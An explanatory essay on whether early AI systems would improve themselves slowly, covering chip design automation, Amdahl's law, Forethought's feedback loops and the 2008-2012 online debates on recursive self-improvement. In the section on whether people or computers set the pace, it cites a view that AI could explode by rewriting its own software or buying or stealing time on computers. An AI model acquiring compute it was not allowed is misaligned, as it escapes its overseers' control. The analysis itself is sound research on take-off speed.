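# Whether early AI systems would improve themselves slowly: hardware, design automation and the need for new architectures

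## The argument that early AI would improve slowly

Recursive self-improvement is the idea that AI systems could do the work that produces more capable AI systems, which would then do that work better. The work includes writing AI software, designing the chips that run it and building the factories that make the chips. If AI took over enough of this work, the pace of AI progress would depend on AI's own abilities and might speed up as they grew. Researchers and writers have long disagreed about how fast this process would run.

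In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the mathematician I. J. Good argued that an ultraintelligent machine would set off an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can.

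Good did not say how fast the intelligence explosion would be. He also started from a machine that outdoes every human at every intellectual task, including chip engineering, whereas the argument for slow improvement concerns earlier and weaker systems. In a remark that fits those systems, quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, he gives the machine the advantage in speed and accuracy at routine calculation, and people the advantage in imagination.

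The take-off is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability at research to far beyond it. A fast take-off lasts months or less, a slow one years or decades. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, spoke in 2008 of weeks or hours, in a passage quoted in the amistrongeryet blog post *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*. *The Singularity Is Still Closer Than It Appears*, by the novelist William Hertling (2014), describes a "hard takeoff" as one that takes minutes, days or weeks.

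Neither Hertling nor Ramez Naam, the writer Hertling was answering, expected machines to race ahead in a matter of days after overtaking humans, though they differed on when machines would overtake us. Naam's essay was titled *The Singularity Is Further Than It Appears*. SelfAwarePatterns' *Are we headed for a Singularity?* (2014) summarized his main point as being that the singularity, the moment when machine intelligence surpasses ours, is more than twenty years away.

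### Five premises

The argument for slow improvement begins with hardware. Process technology is the manufacturing method that determines how small, fast and efficient a chip's transistors are. Chip architecture covers which units a chip has, how they connect and how data moves between them. A factory can use the same process technology to make chips with many different architectures, and a good architecture gets more useful work out of the same transistors.

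"Architecture" can also mean network architecture, the structure of a neural network as distinct from its training data and size. The transformer behind today's language models is an example. A new network architecture is software and can often run on existing chips.

The premises below are a reconstruction. Several people made these points separately over the years, and nobody need hold all five.

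1. Much better AI needs much better hardware.
2. Better hardware needs new process technology and new chip architectures.
3. Software already does the routine part of chip design, so AI would add little there.
4. The rest of the work needs creativity, which an early AI system would lack.
5. Some physical steps take a fixed time, however clever the planner.

Early AI systems would therefore improve themselves slowly, and any take-off would be slow too.

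Tim Dettmers gives a current version of the hardware premise in *Why AGI Will Not Happen*. He thinks debates about superintelligence tend to leave out the physical reality of computation. A milder version allows for some software gains first. One commenter on *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom 2* expected software alone to bring somewhere between a 10-fold and a 1,000-fold improvement before slow, expensive hardware changes slowed progress. The commenter thought the gain might reach about a hundredfold within 6 to 12 months, with the first generations each taking a few months and bringing less than a twofold improvement. A hundredfold gain is nearly seven doublings, so later generations would have to come faster or improve more. As this example shows, a person can believe in a hardware ceiling and still expect AI to reach it quickly.

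Perry Metzger argued in an online thread that early AI would be slow to improve its own chips. Metzger granted that an AI could design new chips and get them manufactured. But even with many months, a large budget and the cooperation of a leading manufacturer such as TSMC, Metzger expected the chips to be perhaps a few times better, and did not expect a miraculous new technology immediately.

The premise about routine work rests on electronic design automation (EDA), the software that turns a description of a chip into a verified layout ready for manufacture. EDA programs need a lot of computing power, and they run more efficiently on the better chips they help design. Yet *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* points out that this feedback has not caused runaway improvement. (From 2008 to 2012, people disputed whether Moore's Law, the regular doubling of transistor counts, already amounted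 to recursive self-improvement.) The example is fair evidence that faster design tools alone do not cause runaway improvement. It is weaker evidence about a future in which AI also does the engineers' part of the work, because people have done that part at human speed in the past.

Communications of the ACM's *AI Reinvents Chip Design* says chip design takes vast theoretical and practical knowledge and "a heaping dose of creativity". Tom's Hardware's *AI is starting to out-design chip engineers in narrow areas* reports that AI has begun to beat engineers in the parts of the design process where the problem has a clear structure and a robust automatic check exists, though a Berkeley researcher says in the article that "there is still a lot of human guidance". This partly supports the argument, but AI's success depends on whether a program can check the answer, and some checkable problems are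 far from routine.

The premise about fixed times is the most specific of the five. A chip factory puts wafers, the thin silicon discs that carry the chips, through thousands of steps. To raise the share of working chips, its engineers run production wafers, analyse the failures, adjust the settings and run more wafers. *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing* argues that even a perfect analyst would have to wait for the data from these runs. Concrete also needs time to cure, and new equipment needs burn-in testing.

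### Slow improvement and new ideas are separate questions

The premises mix the question of whether early AI systems would improve slowly with the question of whether improvement needs new ideas, of the kind that Good attributed to imagination. Either could be true without the other, so the need for a new idea doesn't show that improvement will take a long time.

AI could improve quickly even if improvement needs new ideas. The Singularity Institute, the research organisation that Yudkowsky founded, suspected that AI was primarily a software problem that would require new insight, rather than a hardware problem that Moore's Law would solve. It still expected an intelligence explosion and wanted to make the consequences good. These views are compatible because a new software idea may be hard to find but, once found, can spread to existing computers without anyone having to manufacture new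 hardware.

Finding ideas may not take long either. Computer Architecture Today, a blog for researchers in the field, describes an AI system that produced solutions to research problems in chip architecture in 10 to 20 minutes each. The post concludes that creativity no longer limits the field, and that the hard part is now evaluating ideas and deciding which to trust. Ideas produced this quickly may be bad, but then the delay comes from testing them, which faster simulation and verification would shorten.

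Progress can also be slow when it requires no new ideas. Raising a chip factory's yield, for example, can be slow because engineers must wait for wafers, and building a second copy of an existing factory takes years.

A lack of creativity in AI would slow the whole cycle of improvement as long as people had to supply the ideas, because the cycle could go no faster than they do. But a take-off begins, by definition, when AI has roughly human ability at research, and a system with that ability should be able to have the sort of ideas that human researchers have. A lack of creativity would then delay the start of a take-off without making it any longer. It could make the take-off longer only if AI matches AI researchers while it is still worse than chip architects at their work. That is possible, since the abilities of AI systems are uneven, but it is a narrower claim than the original one.

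Fixed physical times, however, do not shrink as an AI system becomes more intelligent. Concrete takes just as long to cure, for example, though a more intelligent system may find a way to need less of it.

### Three feedback loops

How much the premises matter depends on which part of AI development is improving. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) distinguishes three feedback loops through which better AI could lead to even better AI.

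In the software loop, AI improves training algorithms, data, the refinements that developers add after training, and anything else except computing power. The central example is an AI company where AI does all the research and engineering. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, which designs AI chips, TSMC, which manufactures them, and ASML, which builds the machines that print them. Existing factories then make better chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more factories and more chips, and do all the work this requires, including mining the raw materials.

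Most of the five premises concern only the chip technology loop, which depends on new processes, new chip architectures, routine design and creative design. Fixed times also slow this loop, because factories have to adopt a new technology and then make a stock of chips with it. Fixed times are the main limit on the production loop, which largely avoids the premises about design because a company can get ten times the computing power by making ten times as many chips of an existing type, without inventing anything.

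Little on the list applies to the software loop except the premise that much better AI needs much better hardware. But software has similar obstacles, since better AI may need a new network architecture and testing takes time. Hertling imagined a first AI running on 10,000 computers and built from neural networks that must train on large pools of data, and expected successive improvements to come slowly because each candidate would take so long to test and qualify.

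Forethought also roughly estimated how strong each loop is. A loop accelerates if doubling the inputs more than doubles the output, because each doubling then takes less time than the one before. Forethought measured the room for growth in effective compute, which counts better methods as extra computing power. Its estimates of acceleration exclude human obstacles such as regulation and war.

| Loop | Premises that apply most directly | Chance that the loop accelerates by itself | Room before physical limits |
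|---|---|---|---|
| AI software | Need for better hardware | About 50% | About 10¹² times |
| Chip technology | New processes and architectures; routine work already automated; creativity; fixed times | About 65% | About 10⁶ times |
| Chip production | Fixed times | About 80% | About 10⁵ times, with energy captured on Earth |

The figure for chip technology partly supports the premise about new processes and architectures. Forethought estimates that only about a hundredfold of that millionfold improvement is possible within the current chip-making paradigm. The rest would need technology that approaches a basic physical limit on energy efficiency.

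The likely order of the loops counts against the argument as a whole. Forethought expects AI to take over software first, since the work is entirely virtual and AI companies have direct access to their own data and workflows. Chip technology comes later, partly because experts pass much of their knowledge from master to apprentice and partly because hardware experiments are physical. Production comes last because it needs advanced robots. The premises apply least to the software loop, which would start first and also has the shortest delays. If software improvements alone can take AI far beyond human ability, the difficulty of chip design hardly affects the speed of take-off. The argument therefore depends more on the hardware premise than on the other four combined.

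Even if the argument holds and software soon runs out of improvements, the take-off need not stay slow. In one scenario that Forethought finds fairly plausible, software and chip technology are too weak to accelerate progress, and AI keeps improving at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 while the factories catch up. Progress then accelerates and eventually becomes extremely fast, because physical limits are still far away.

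### Amdahl's law

A simple piece of arithmetic ties the premises together. Computer engineers call it Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, and it gives the gain from speeding up one part of a job:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the part that is sped up, s is how many times faster that part becomes, and S is how many times faster the whole job becomes. Suppose a project takes ten months and AI can speed up 40% of it. If AI does that part ten times as fast, the four months shrink to 0.4 and the project takes 6.4 months, so it runs 1.56 times as fast. Even if AI does that part instantly, the other 60% still takes six months, so the project cannot run more than 1.67 times as fast, however much the AI improves.

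The premise that AI adds little to chip design is an application of this law. If software has already reduced routine work to a small share of the schedule, speeding up that work further saves little time. Creative work that AI cannot do and physical steps that nobody can speed up still take as long as before.

Steve Newman applied the same reasoning to AI research in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (2025). The essay criticizes *AI 2027*, a forecast in which AI speeds up AI research 5-fold, then 25-fold, 250-fold and 2,000-fold. In the discussion below the essay, Newman imagined research as 200 activities that each take up at least 0.1% of the work. Even if AI is superhuman at 190 of them, the other ten make up at least 1% of the work, so research can run at most 100 times as fast if AI gives little help with those ten.

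Commenters replied that the forecast's "superhuman AI researcher" is by definition better than the best people at the whole job, so no activities would be left at human speed. The remaining limit would be the computing power available for experiments. In a follow-up, *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*, Newman acknowledged misreading that milestone but still found the very high speed-ups hard to believe. Newman had also acknowledged that the calculation is too simple, because a system that chooses its experiments extremely well can partly make up for experiments that run no faster.

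Whether Amdahl's law supports a slow take-off depends on the share of the work that AI cannot speed up, so the argument needs an estimate of that share. If the share is 60%, progress that would have taken 100 years at the old pace would still take at least 60. If it is 1%, the same progress could take as little as one year.

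## Chip engineers already use computers: the dispute of 2008 to 2012

The chip industry's long use of design software gives some evidence about that share. Between 2008 and 2012, bloggers and forum commenters argued about how much computers had sped up computer design, and whether Moore's Law was therefore already a kind of recursive self-improvement. They had few measurements, but one had worked at Intel and another wrote chip design software.

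Tim Tyler, a programmer who joined several of these discussions, argued in the essay *The Intelligence Explosion Is Happening Now* that self-improvement was already under way. Tyler pointed out that nobody could design a modern processor without computers or build one without sophisticated machinery. In Tyler's view, an intelligence explosion requires only an intelligent system that can modify its own algorithm, not Good's ultraintelligent machine, and people working with machines already form such a system.

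Tyler also expected no sudden jump in speed when the last person leaves the process, because machines take over from people one task at a time. Programmers had already handed over chores such as managing memory and rearranging code. Once machines wrote most of the code, people would still review it, but less and less often. On this view, Moore's Law is a representative example of self-improvement, and there is little reason to expect a break in the trend.

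### A test for feedback

Yudkowsky answered in December 2008 with the post *Sustained Strong Recursion*, which begins with an example from personal finance. Someone who earns $100,000 a year buys a $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year, and spends the $500. Total earnings after t years rise from 100,000t to 100,500t dollars, which is still a straight line. Exponential growth requires reinvestment, over and over. If the same person starts with $100,000 in bonds at 5% and puts 80% of the interest into more bonds, the holdings y follow

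dy/dt = 0.8 × 0.05 × y, so y = $100,000 × e^(0.04t)

Yudkowsky's general test for a strong feedback loop was whether adding to the accumulated output increases the rate of output. For example, a windfall of $10,000 raises the later income of someone who habitually reinvests, but not of someone who spends it all. A compiler that optimises its own code fails the test because it speeds itself up once and then stops, much as buying a single bond raises a person's income only once.

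To apply the test to Moore's Law, Yudkowsky imagined that Intel's engineers had to work with computers from 1998, then ten years old. He also imagined giving them computers from 2018 in sealed boxes, so that they could use the speed without learning how the machines worked. He guessed that a doubling that normally took eighteen months might take nineteen with the old computers and seventeen with the new ones. He did not think computing power was holding the engineers back, since he supposed that Intel spent far less on it than on salaries and factories. He had never worked at Intel, and he invited corrections from anyone who had.

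Tyler replied in the comments that this was the wrong calculation, because although Intel's chips might do little for productivity inside Intel, they also helped the people who wrote Intel's software tools, designed its other equipment and put useful material on the internet. The objection to the test is reasonable, since setting the whole world back to 1998 computers would surely slow Intel more than setting back Intel alone. Tyler didn't estimate how much more.

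### Engineers who run on chips

By contrast, *Sustained Strong Recursion* describes a case that would pass the test. In this case, the engineers are uploads, human minds running as software, and they run on the chips their own factories make. The rest of the economy runs on those chips too, and everyone acts and senses through robots that speed up at the same rate.

In the ordinary world, let s be the speed of computers and t the time on the calendar. With a unit of time that makes the constants drop out, Moore's Law is

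s = R(t) = e^t

where R is the curve that relates research to computer speed. People think at a constant speed, so a year on the calendar is also a year of research. The historical record therefore fits two hypotheses equally well: that computer speed depends on calendar time, or that it depends on the time researchers spend thinking, experimenting and building. Yudkowsky preferred the hypothesis about research time, because research causes better chips and the motion of the planets doesn't.

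Let y be the amount of research time that the uploads have lived through. They live at speed s, so y increases by s for each unit of calendar time. And s depends on y through the same curve as before:

dy/dt = s = R(y) = e^y

Rearranging gives e^(−y) dy = dt. Integrating both sides gives −e^(−y) = t − C, where C is a constant, and therefore

y = −ln(C − t)

As t approaches C, y goes to infinity. So does the speed of the computers, which equals 1/(C − t).

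The process is easier to picture in steps. The first doubling takes 18 months. The engineers then think twice as fast, so their next 18 months of research take 9 calendar months, and the 18 after that take 4.5. The series 18 + 9 + 4.5 + … adds up to 36 months. The equation gives a shorter time, about 26 months, because it assumes the engineers speed up continuously rather than only at the end of each doubling.

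Yudkowsky did not expect any of this to happen, because infinite computation in a finite time would break the known laws of physics and the research curve would flatten at some point. If chips stagnated for ten years of research time, the uploads would have to live through all ten, but at 64 times human speed that would take about eight calendar weeks. He also thought the scenario skipped the interesting part of the problem, since its minds become faster but no smarter. He used it to contrast the uploads with ordinary engineers. Chips from six doublings ahead would make the uploads' progress 64 times as fast, whereas he thought engineers with chips from 2018 would gain about one month in every eighteen.

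The mathematics is sound, but it depends heavily on the robots, because every step in the cycle, including the factory, has to speed up along with the chips. Anyone who believes that some physical steps take a fixed time will reject that assumption. Yudkowsky allowed for a weaker version of this worry. He said that if hands and senses are the scarce resource, the equation should use the curve for their improvement instead of the curve for chips.

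### An answer from Intel

One commenter objected that nobody could simulate the newest research chips on 1998 hardware. Yudkowsky answered that Intel would cluster many old computers, spend somewhat more money and continue at nearly the same pace. He conceded that simulating the physics of new chip technologies might be a problem.

Jed Harris, who had worked at Intel, including two years in its process engineering area, then joined the comment thread. In his experience, more computing power led to faster progress, probably in close to direct proportion. A chip's speed depends on its critical paths, the slowest routes signals take through the circuit. Engineers ran physically realistic simulations to find these paths and check the fixes, and better simulations let them leave less safety margin. Shrinking an existing design still required this work, because the physics changes with size and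 the critical paths move in ways that are hard to predict.

Harris's other example came from chip manufacturing. A colleague had found a way to watch a running chip with a scanning electron microscope, which works because the charges in the chip affect the electron beam. The colleague wrote much of the control software and used the tool to find the cause of serious manufacturing problems that nobody had managed to diagnose. Harris thought this was typical, and that progress often depended on how quickly people could try out new computer-based tools. Harris added that faster computers let them use software that was less efficient but easier to change.

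Yudkowsky asked for a rough size of the effect. Harris found it easier to imagine an Intel that always had computers from ten years in the future, and guessed that its design cycles would run hundreds of times faster with the same designers and the same tolerance for bugs. Harris reasoned that design cycles had stayed about the same length while chips became hundreds of times more complex, so the extra computing power must have done the extra work. "Hundreds" is a little high if computing power doubles every 18 months, since that gives about a hundredfold gain in ten years, but even a hundredfold change in design time is far larger than one month in eighteen.

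Harris cautiously assumed that extra computing power would not speed up process development at all, because he had never been a process designer and knew that the work needed many physical experiments. The manufacturing process limits how many transistors fit on a chip, so under this assumption an Intel with future computers could design chips far faster but could not put more transistors on them.

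This brings the two estimates closer together than they first appear. Strictly, Moore's Law is about the number of transistors, and it keeps its old pace if process development does, more or less as Yudkowsky guessed. But he was using the name loosely for exponential trends in computing in general, and the testimony counts against him on what a chip can do with a given number of transistors. His reply to Harris also counts against him, because he admitted there that he had had no idea Intel depended so heavily on physics simulations.

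Harris thought that, with experiments so quick, Intel's designers would have tried much more radical architectures rather than producing the same sort of chip hundreds of times more often, which would make little economic sense. Harris mentioned chips without a central clock, chips that work with values other than 0 and 1, and chips with far more going on at once, since only about a tenth of the devices on a chip changed state at each tick. With hundreds of times less computing power, designers would have become very conservative and stayed well away from any possible timing error.

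These are guesses by one engineer, Harris, who presented them as thinking aloud. Still, they cast some doubt on the premise that better hardware has to wait for a creative mind. In Harris's account, chip designers in the 2000s already had unusual ideas for architectures but didn't pursue them because testing them cost too much. An AI system could therefore help a good deal by making the tests cheaper, even if it had no special gift for invention.

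### What counts as recursion

The economist Robin Hanson had been debating the speed of AI progress with Yudkowsky for weeks, in posts later collected as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). He objected to the word "recursive". If it means that growth accelerates, he argued, it is an open question whether any particular system is recursive, even one in which sped-up researchers study how to speed themselves up. If it means that two things help each other grow, recursive systems are common and many never accelerate. Hanson also found the model of the uploads extremely stark, because it left out things that even the simplest economic growth models include.

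Yudkowsky replied that he meant neither. He used "adding a recursion" to mean going from y = F(t) to dy/dt = F(y). The phrase describes how one version of a system differs from another, and the change need not produce an explosion. If F is flat, a system can stay still for a billion years. Hanson answered that the argument about Intel contained no differential equations. Yudkowsky seemed to be asking there only whether computers had a "tremendous" or a "fractional" effect on progress, and Hanson could not see how to distinguish the two.

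Hanson was right about the word, whose meaning shifted during the argument, but the test doesn't need it. A change from eighteen months to seventeen and a hundredfold change in design time are both measurable in principle, whatever people call the system that produced them.

Hanson also cited the case of Douglas Engelbart, a computer pioneer who proposed in 1962 using computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools. Engelbart then led a team that used its own tools to make better ones, and in 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Yet the tools did not make the team radically more productive, even at improving tools, and Engelbart lost most of the funding in the early 1970s. Hanson and Yudkowsky gave different explanations, which could both be true. Hanson argued that a tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few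 large ones, and that these usually come from a big community of builders and users. Yudkowsky argued that each improvement sped up the team's engineering too little to sustain further improvement.

Towards the end of the debate, Hanson argued that dozens of factors develop together in a real economy, and many of them speed each other up. The result is usually exponential growth, with rare jumps to a faster rate. If a modeller picks two factors that help each other and ignores the rest, including diminishing returns, the equations can easily run to infinity. A real explosion would require the feedback loop to be much stronger than everything working against it. This is a good reason not to read the uploads as a forecast, and Yudkowsky himself had said not to.

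### The curve of capability

In 2010 an AI researcher on an online forum turned steady growth into a general rule, "the curve of capability", under which each doubling of resources increases capability by about the same amount. The researcher had added half a megabyte of memory to a home computer in the late 1980s, and 2,048 megabytes to another about two decades later. The later upgrade was some four thousand times larger, but both doubled the machine's memory and felt about equally useful. Chess programs gain roughly the same number of rating points from each doubling of computing power, and Go programs had started to do the same once they adopted a search method that could use the extra power.

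In chip design, the example relevant to self-improvement, each generation of computers helps to design the next, but designing the next in the same time takes twice as much computing power. This agrees with Harris's observation that design cycles had stayed the same length. The researcher accepted that this was strong recursive self-improvement, but concluded that it leads to steady exponential growth and no explosion. If that was wrong, people should have seen sustained growth faster than exponential wherever a process fed its output back into itself, as in chip design, programming tools or the self-modifying program Eurisko.

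Some of the examples are weaker than they look. Tyler, who broadly agreed with the conclusion, pointed out that chess ratings are logarithmic, so a constant gain in points means an exponential gain in the odds of winning. Another commenter cited a 129-digit number that cryptographers had published as a factoring challenge. One early estimate was that factoring it would take on the order of a quadrillion years. People did it in less than two decades, mostly because mathematicians found better algorithms. The researcher replied that, as in Amdahl's law, a new algorithm usually speeds up only a small part of a larger task. An applied mathematician answered that breakthroughs in that field often speed up the main part.

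There is also a gap in the mathematics. The researcher described the curve as a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes. Suppose that capability c drives its own growth according to

dc/dt = c^p

where p is the slope of that line. Growth is exponential only if p is exactly 1. If p is larger, c goes to infinity in a finite time, as the uploads do, and if p is smaller, growth falls behind an exponential. A straight line is therefore compatible with all three outcomes. The history of chips suggests that p was close to 1 while people did much of the work, and even that is uncertain, because the industry kept adding researchers and money from outside the loop. It doesn't tell us what p would be for a process without people in it.

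### Whether people or computers set the pace

Several commenters made this objection in plainer terms. One wrote that a process can go no faster than its slowest step, and that unless Intel's research department did nothing except press a button marked "make a new CPU design", the slowest step was probably the one that needed human brains. As long as that step remained, the process would run on a human timescale. The researcher replied that there would always be some bottleneck outside the part that was improving, if only the need for information from the real world. That is true, but the next bottleneck might not appear until the process was running far faster than people can follow.

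*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) applied the same reasoning to the whole of history. The gains from agriculture, science and computers compounded, but people could never use them to give themselves larger brains, faster neurons or better low-level algorithms for thinking. An AI system could make improvements of that kind to itself. Yudkowsky compared this to a nuclear reaction, whose course depends on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. If k is below one, the reaction dies out. If it is slightly above one, the reaction grows at a manageable rate, which was roughly how he understood Hanson's picture of the economy. If it is well above one, the reaction explodes. Yudkowsky expected AI to be in the explosive range because it could rewrite its own software, or buy or steal time on existing computers. Neither requires new chip factories, so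 his case depended little on how fast Intel could design chips.

A commenter who developed computer-aided design (CAD) programs for the chip industry, the same kind of software as EDA, disagreed that people were the slow step. The commenter reported that the time these programs took to run was a major bottleneck in designing the next generation of computers, and that users were very interested in making them faster. Harris, also from inside the industry, likewise thought that computing power held design back.

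The counter-argument was that if computing power was the limit and the work could run on many machines at once, a chip maker should have kept, say, 30% of its own chips, built supercomputers out of them and pulled ahead of its competitors. A commenter in a 2012 thread argued similarly. Processor clock speeds had stopped rising exponentially, yet Moore's Law had continued, so the engineers evidently did not depend on ever faster single processors. But if they could use many processors in parallel, Intel could have bought more to speed up the work. For Harris to be right, parallel software would have had to improve at just the rate that kept Moore's Law steady, which seemed too much of a coincidence.

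Another commenter in the 2012 thread gave an economic answer. A chip maker plans its designs years ahead and buys enough computing power to keep to the schedule at the lowest cost. If an engineer spends perhaps 30% of the time waiting for simulations, that limits what it is worth paying to make them faster, especially when computers at the same price will be twice as fast in a year or two. The 30% was only an illustration, but it shows how both sides could be partly right. The engineer would notice the waiting every day, but even infinitely fast computers would make the engineer only about 1.4 times as productive, which would not justify buying far more processors.

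### A twelvefold speed-up

The commenter who doubted Harris in 2012 also saw that the question of whether simulation explained the pace of Moore's Law had been confused with the question of whether it would slow an AI system that had taken over the engineers' work. Simulation could easily slow such a system even if it did not explain Moore's Law, because the computer time would remain after the human time was gone. The commenter supposed that a year of progress needs one full month of computation on the best machines available. Without the human time, the same progress would take a month, which is twelve times as fast. The commenter called this pretty fast, though not a hard take-off.

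The estimate depends entirely on the assumption that a year of progress needs one month of computation. If simulation takes 30% of the time, as in the other commenter's illustration, removing people speeds up progress only 3.3-fold. The estimate also leaves out the factory, which Harris had treated as the part that computing power might not speed up. If a year of progress also needs three months of physical experiments, and these cannot overlap with the computation, it would still take four months, and progress would be three times as fast.

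Still, a twelvefold speed-up would be dramatic even if growth stayed steady. If chips become harder to simulate as quickly as they become faster, the month of computation remains a month. A doubling that used to take 18 months then takes six weeks, which makes eight doublings, or a 256-fold improvement, in a year. The curve of capability could be correct and the take-off still fast by most people's standards, because the rule describes the shape of the growth and the argument for slow improvement depends on its rate.

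The same arithmetic bears on Tyler's expectation that people would leave the process too gradually to cause a jump. With one month of computation and eleven months of human work in each year of progress, the speed-up depends on how much of the human work AI has taken over:

| Human work that AI has taken over | Time for a year's progress | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 1 |
| 50% | 6.5 months | 1.8 |
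| 90% | 2.1 months | 5.7 |
| 99% | 1.1 months | 10.8 |
| All | 1 month | 12 |

The table assumes that AI does its share of the work instantly, which overstates the speedup. Even so, automating the first half of the human work doesn't quite double the pace, while automating the last tenth more than doubles it. Design software may therefore have produced only modest acceleration over decades, and that would be little evidence of how much automating the last of the human work would help. Tyler's occasional code reviews would matter more than they seem to, because a two-week review lengthens a cycle that otherwise takes a month by half.

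## What chip design software automates and what it leaves to engineers

Software took over some steps of chip design decades ago, while engineers still do most of the work in others. A 32-bit adder, the circuit inside a processor that adds two whole numbers, is small enough to follow through every step.

### An adder from specification to tape-out

A project starts with a specification of what the chip must do, how fast, with how much power and at what price. Engineers and managers write it, mostly in ordinary language, based on what they know about the customers. The adder's specification might require one addition per tick of a 2-gigahertz clock, which leaves 500 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) for each.

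Architects turn the specification into an architecture by deciding how many adders the chip has, where their inputs come from and where their results go. Simulators estimate how fast typical programs would run on each proposed design, but people usually come up with the designs and choose between them.

Engineers then write register-transfer level (RTL) code, which describes the values a chip stores and how it computes the next ones at each clock tick. The adder takes one line, roughly "at the next tick, store a plus b", which doesn't mention transistors or logic gates. The engineer still has to decide small details that the specification left open, such as what happens when the sum doesn't fit in 32 bits.

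Verification engineers check the RTL against the specification. A simulator testing a billion pairs a second would take almost 600 years to try all 2⁶⁴ pairs of 32-bit numbers. Engineers therefore simulate a sample, weighted towards awkward cases, and measure how much of the design the tests have exercised. A formal verification program can instead prove that a property holds for every input. This is easy for an adder, but for a whole processor engineers usually prove only selected properties. With either method, people still have to define correct behaviour and decide when the remaining risk of a bug is small enough.

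Software automates most of the next step, logic synthesis. The program starts from the RTL and a library of ready-made gates, and searches for a network of gates that meets the engineers' targets for speed, area and power. The simplest adder passes a carry from each bit to the next, as people do on paper. If each bit takes 20 picoseconds, 32 bits take 640, which is too slow. Another kind of adder combines the carries in a tree, which needs only five levels for 32 bits. It is much faster but needs more gates and wires. Researchers were still publishing new tree adders in the 1970s and 1980s. The program now picks a suitable adder without help, and most engineers never see the choice. A second program proves that the gates compute the same function as the RTL.

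Floorplanning sets the positions of a block's macros, which are large ready-made components, mostly memories. Engineers have often done this by hand, using software to estimate the results. The adder is too small to be a macro, but if the memory holding its inputs is on the far side of the block, moving the inputs to the adder may take longer than adding them.

Placement software then finds a spot for each of the adder's gates, along with perhaps millions of others, and routing software finds a path for every wire through the layers of metal above them. Both are designed to keep connections short and avoid congestion, where too many wires need the same space. Engineers set the limits and inspect the result, but they don't draw the wires in an ordinary digital block.

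Timing analysis adds up the delays along each path. Suppose the adder's slowest path takes 510 picoseconds, longer than one clock tick. The software can swap in faster gates or move some of them closer together. If that fails, an engineer has to choose whether to rewrite the RTL, spread the addition over two ticks or slow the clock for the whole chip. Other programs check that the supply voltage doesn't sag when many gates switch at once, and that every shape in the layout obeys the factory's rules. Managers then approve the tape-out, which sends the finished design to the factory.

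Programs make nearly all the decisions, by number, from synthesis onwards. Igor Markov, a longtime researcher in the field, told Tom's Hardware that people once considered wire routing a distinctly human skill and thought logic synthesis too abstract to automate. He said EDA "has always been a type of AI, because it automated what people did".

### What the tools saved

In the 1990s the chip industry feared that design tools were improving too slowly. Spencer and Seitz (1997), in *Engines of Progress*, put annual growth at about 60% for chip complexity and about 20% for designers' productivity. At those rates, a design team would have to grow 18-fold in ten years to make full use of the newest chips. Foster (2013), in *Why the design productivity gap never happened*, gives the figures in the industry's warning as 40% and 20%, which would require less than fivefold growth. Foster notes that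 the industry never felt the effects.

The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), a forecast the industry used to publish, estimated how much new tools and methods had reduced the cost of designing chips. ITRS's *Design* (2001) estimated that a chip for a handheld organiser cost about $15 million to design, and would have cost $342 million without the tools and methods introduced since 1993. ITRS's *Design* (2011) gave $25.7 million for a chip in a portable consumer device, against about $7.7 billion without the innovations. At that price, companies would have made simpler chips instead.

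The estimate is based on the number of logic gates one designer can complete in a year, which rose from 4,000 in 1990 to 1.2 million in 2011. The portable device's chip had about 49 million gates, so it needed about 41 designer-years. At the 1990 rate, it would have needed more than 12,000.

A 300-fold gain looks like a triumph of software. But the ITRS counted reuse as an innovation alongside tools, and designers got credit for gates that they or others had designed earlier. Its list of innovations, multiplied together by type, gives a rather different picture:

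| Source of the gain, 1990 to 2011 | What it includes | Gain in gates per designer |
|---|---|---|
| Tools and modelling | Placement and routing by the design team, integrated design and verification software, models more abstract than RTL | About 5 times |
| Reuse | Ready-made blocks of growing size, many identical processor cores on one chip | About 37 times |
| Staffing | Engineers able to take a block through every step from RTL to layout | About 1.6 times |

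The gains from reuse can't be cleanly separated from the gains from software, because synthesis can fit the RTL of an old block to a new manufacturing process. The count also starts in 1990, so it leaves out whatever automation had saved before then, and ITRS cites a Japanese estimate of 1999 productivity at least six times as high as its own. Still, the tools left engineers a great deal of design work, and companies coped largely by reusing existing blocks.

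### Half the schedule

Much of the remaining work is verification. According to ITRS, verification engineers already outnumbered design engineers two to one on microprocessor teams in 2001. Ten years later, ITRS described verification as a bottleneck that had reached "crisis proportions".

Surveys by Siemens EDA, which sells verification software, found that verification took an average of 49% of chip project time in 2007 and 56% in 2010 and 2012. The company's *IC/ASIC Resource Trends* gave 53% for 2018. Its *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), which had 604 participants, found that the share was still roughly half and that most projects were behind schedule. Siemens changed how it recruited participants in 2024, so comparisons with earlier years are rough. Engineers now check far larger chips in about the same share of project time, but new tools have not made verification a minor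 part of the job.

The checks also miss a lot. Among participants working on chips with a fixed, custom design, only 5% reported in 2026 that the first manufactured version needed no redesign, down from 14.4% in 2024, according to a post about the survey, Siemens EDA's *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026). When a chip does need a redesign, engineers have to revise it and send it to the factory again.

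Engineers already use AI in this work, but mostly for separate tasks. In Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification* (2026), 82.8% of participants reported using AI beyond trials, mainly to find the causes of bugs and to write tests. Only 9.0% called it broadly integrated across verification. The survey counted older machine learning and optimisation as AI, so the 82.8% figure probably overstates the use of recent models. The main barriers participants named included lack of trust and poor connections to existing tools, but not cost.

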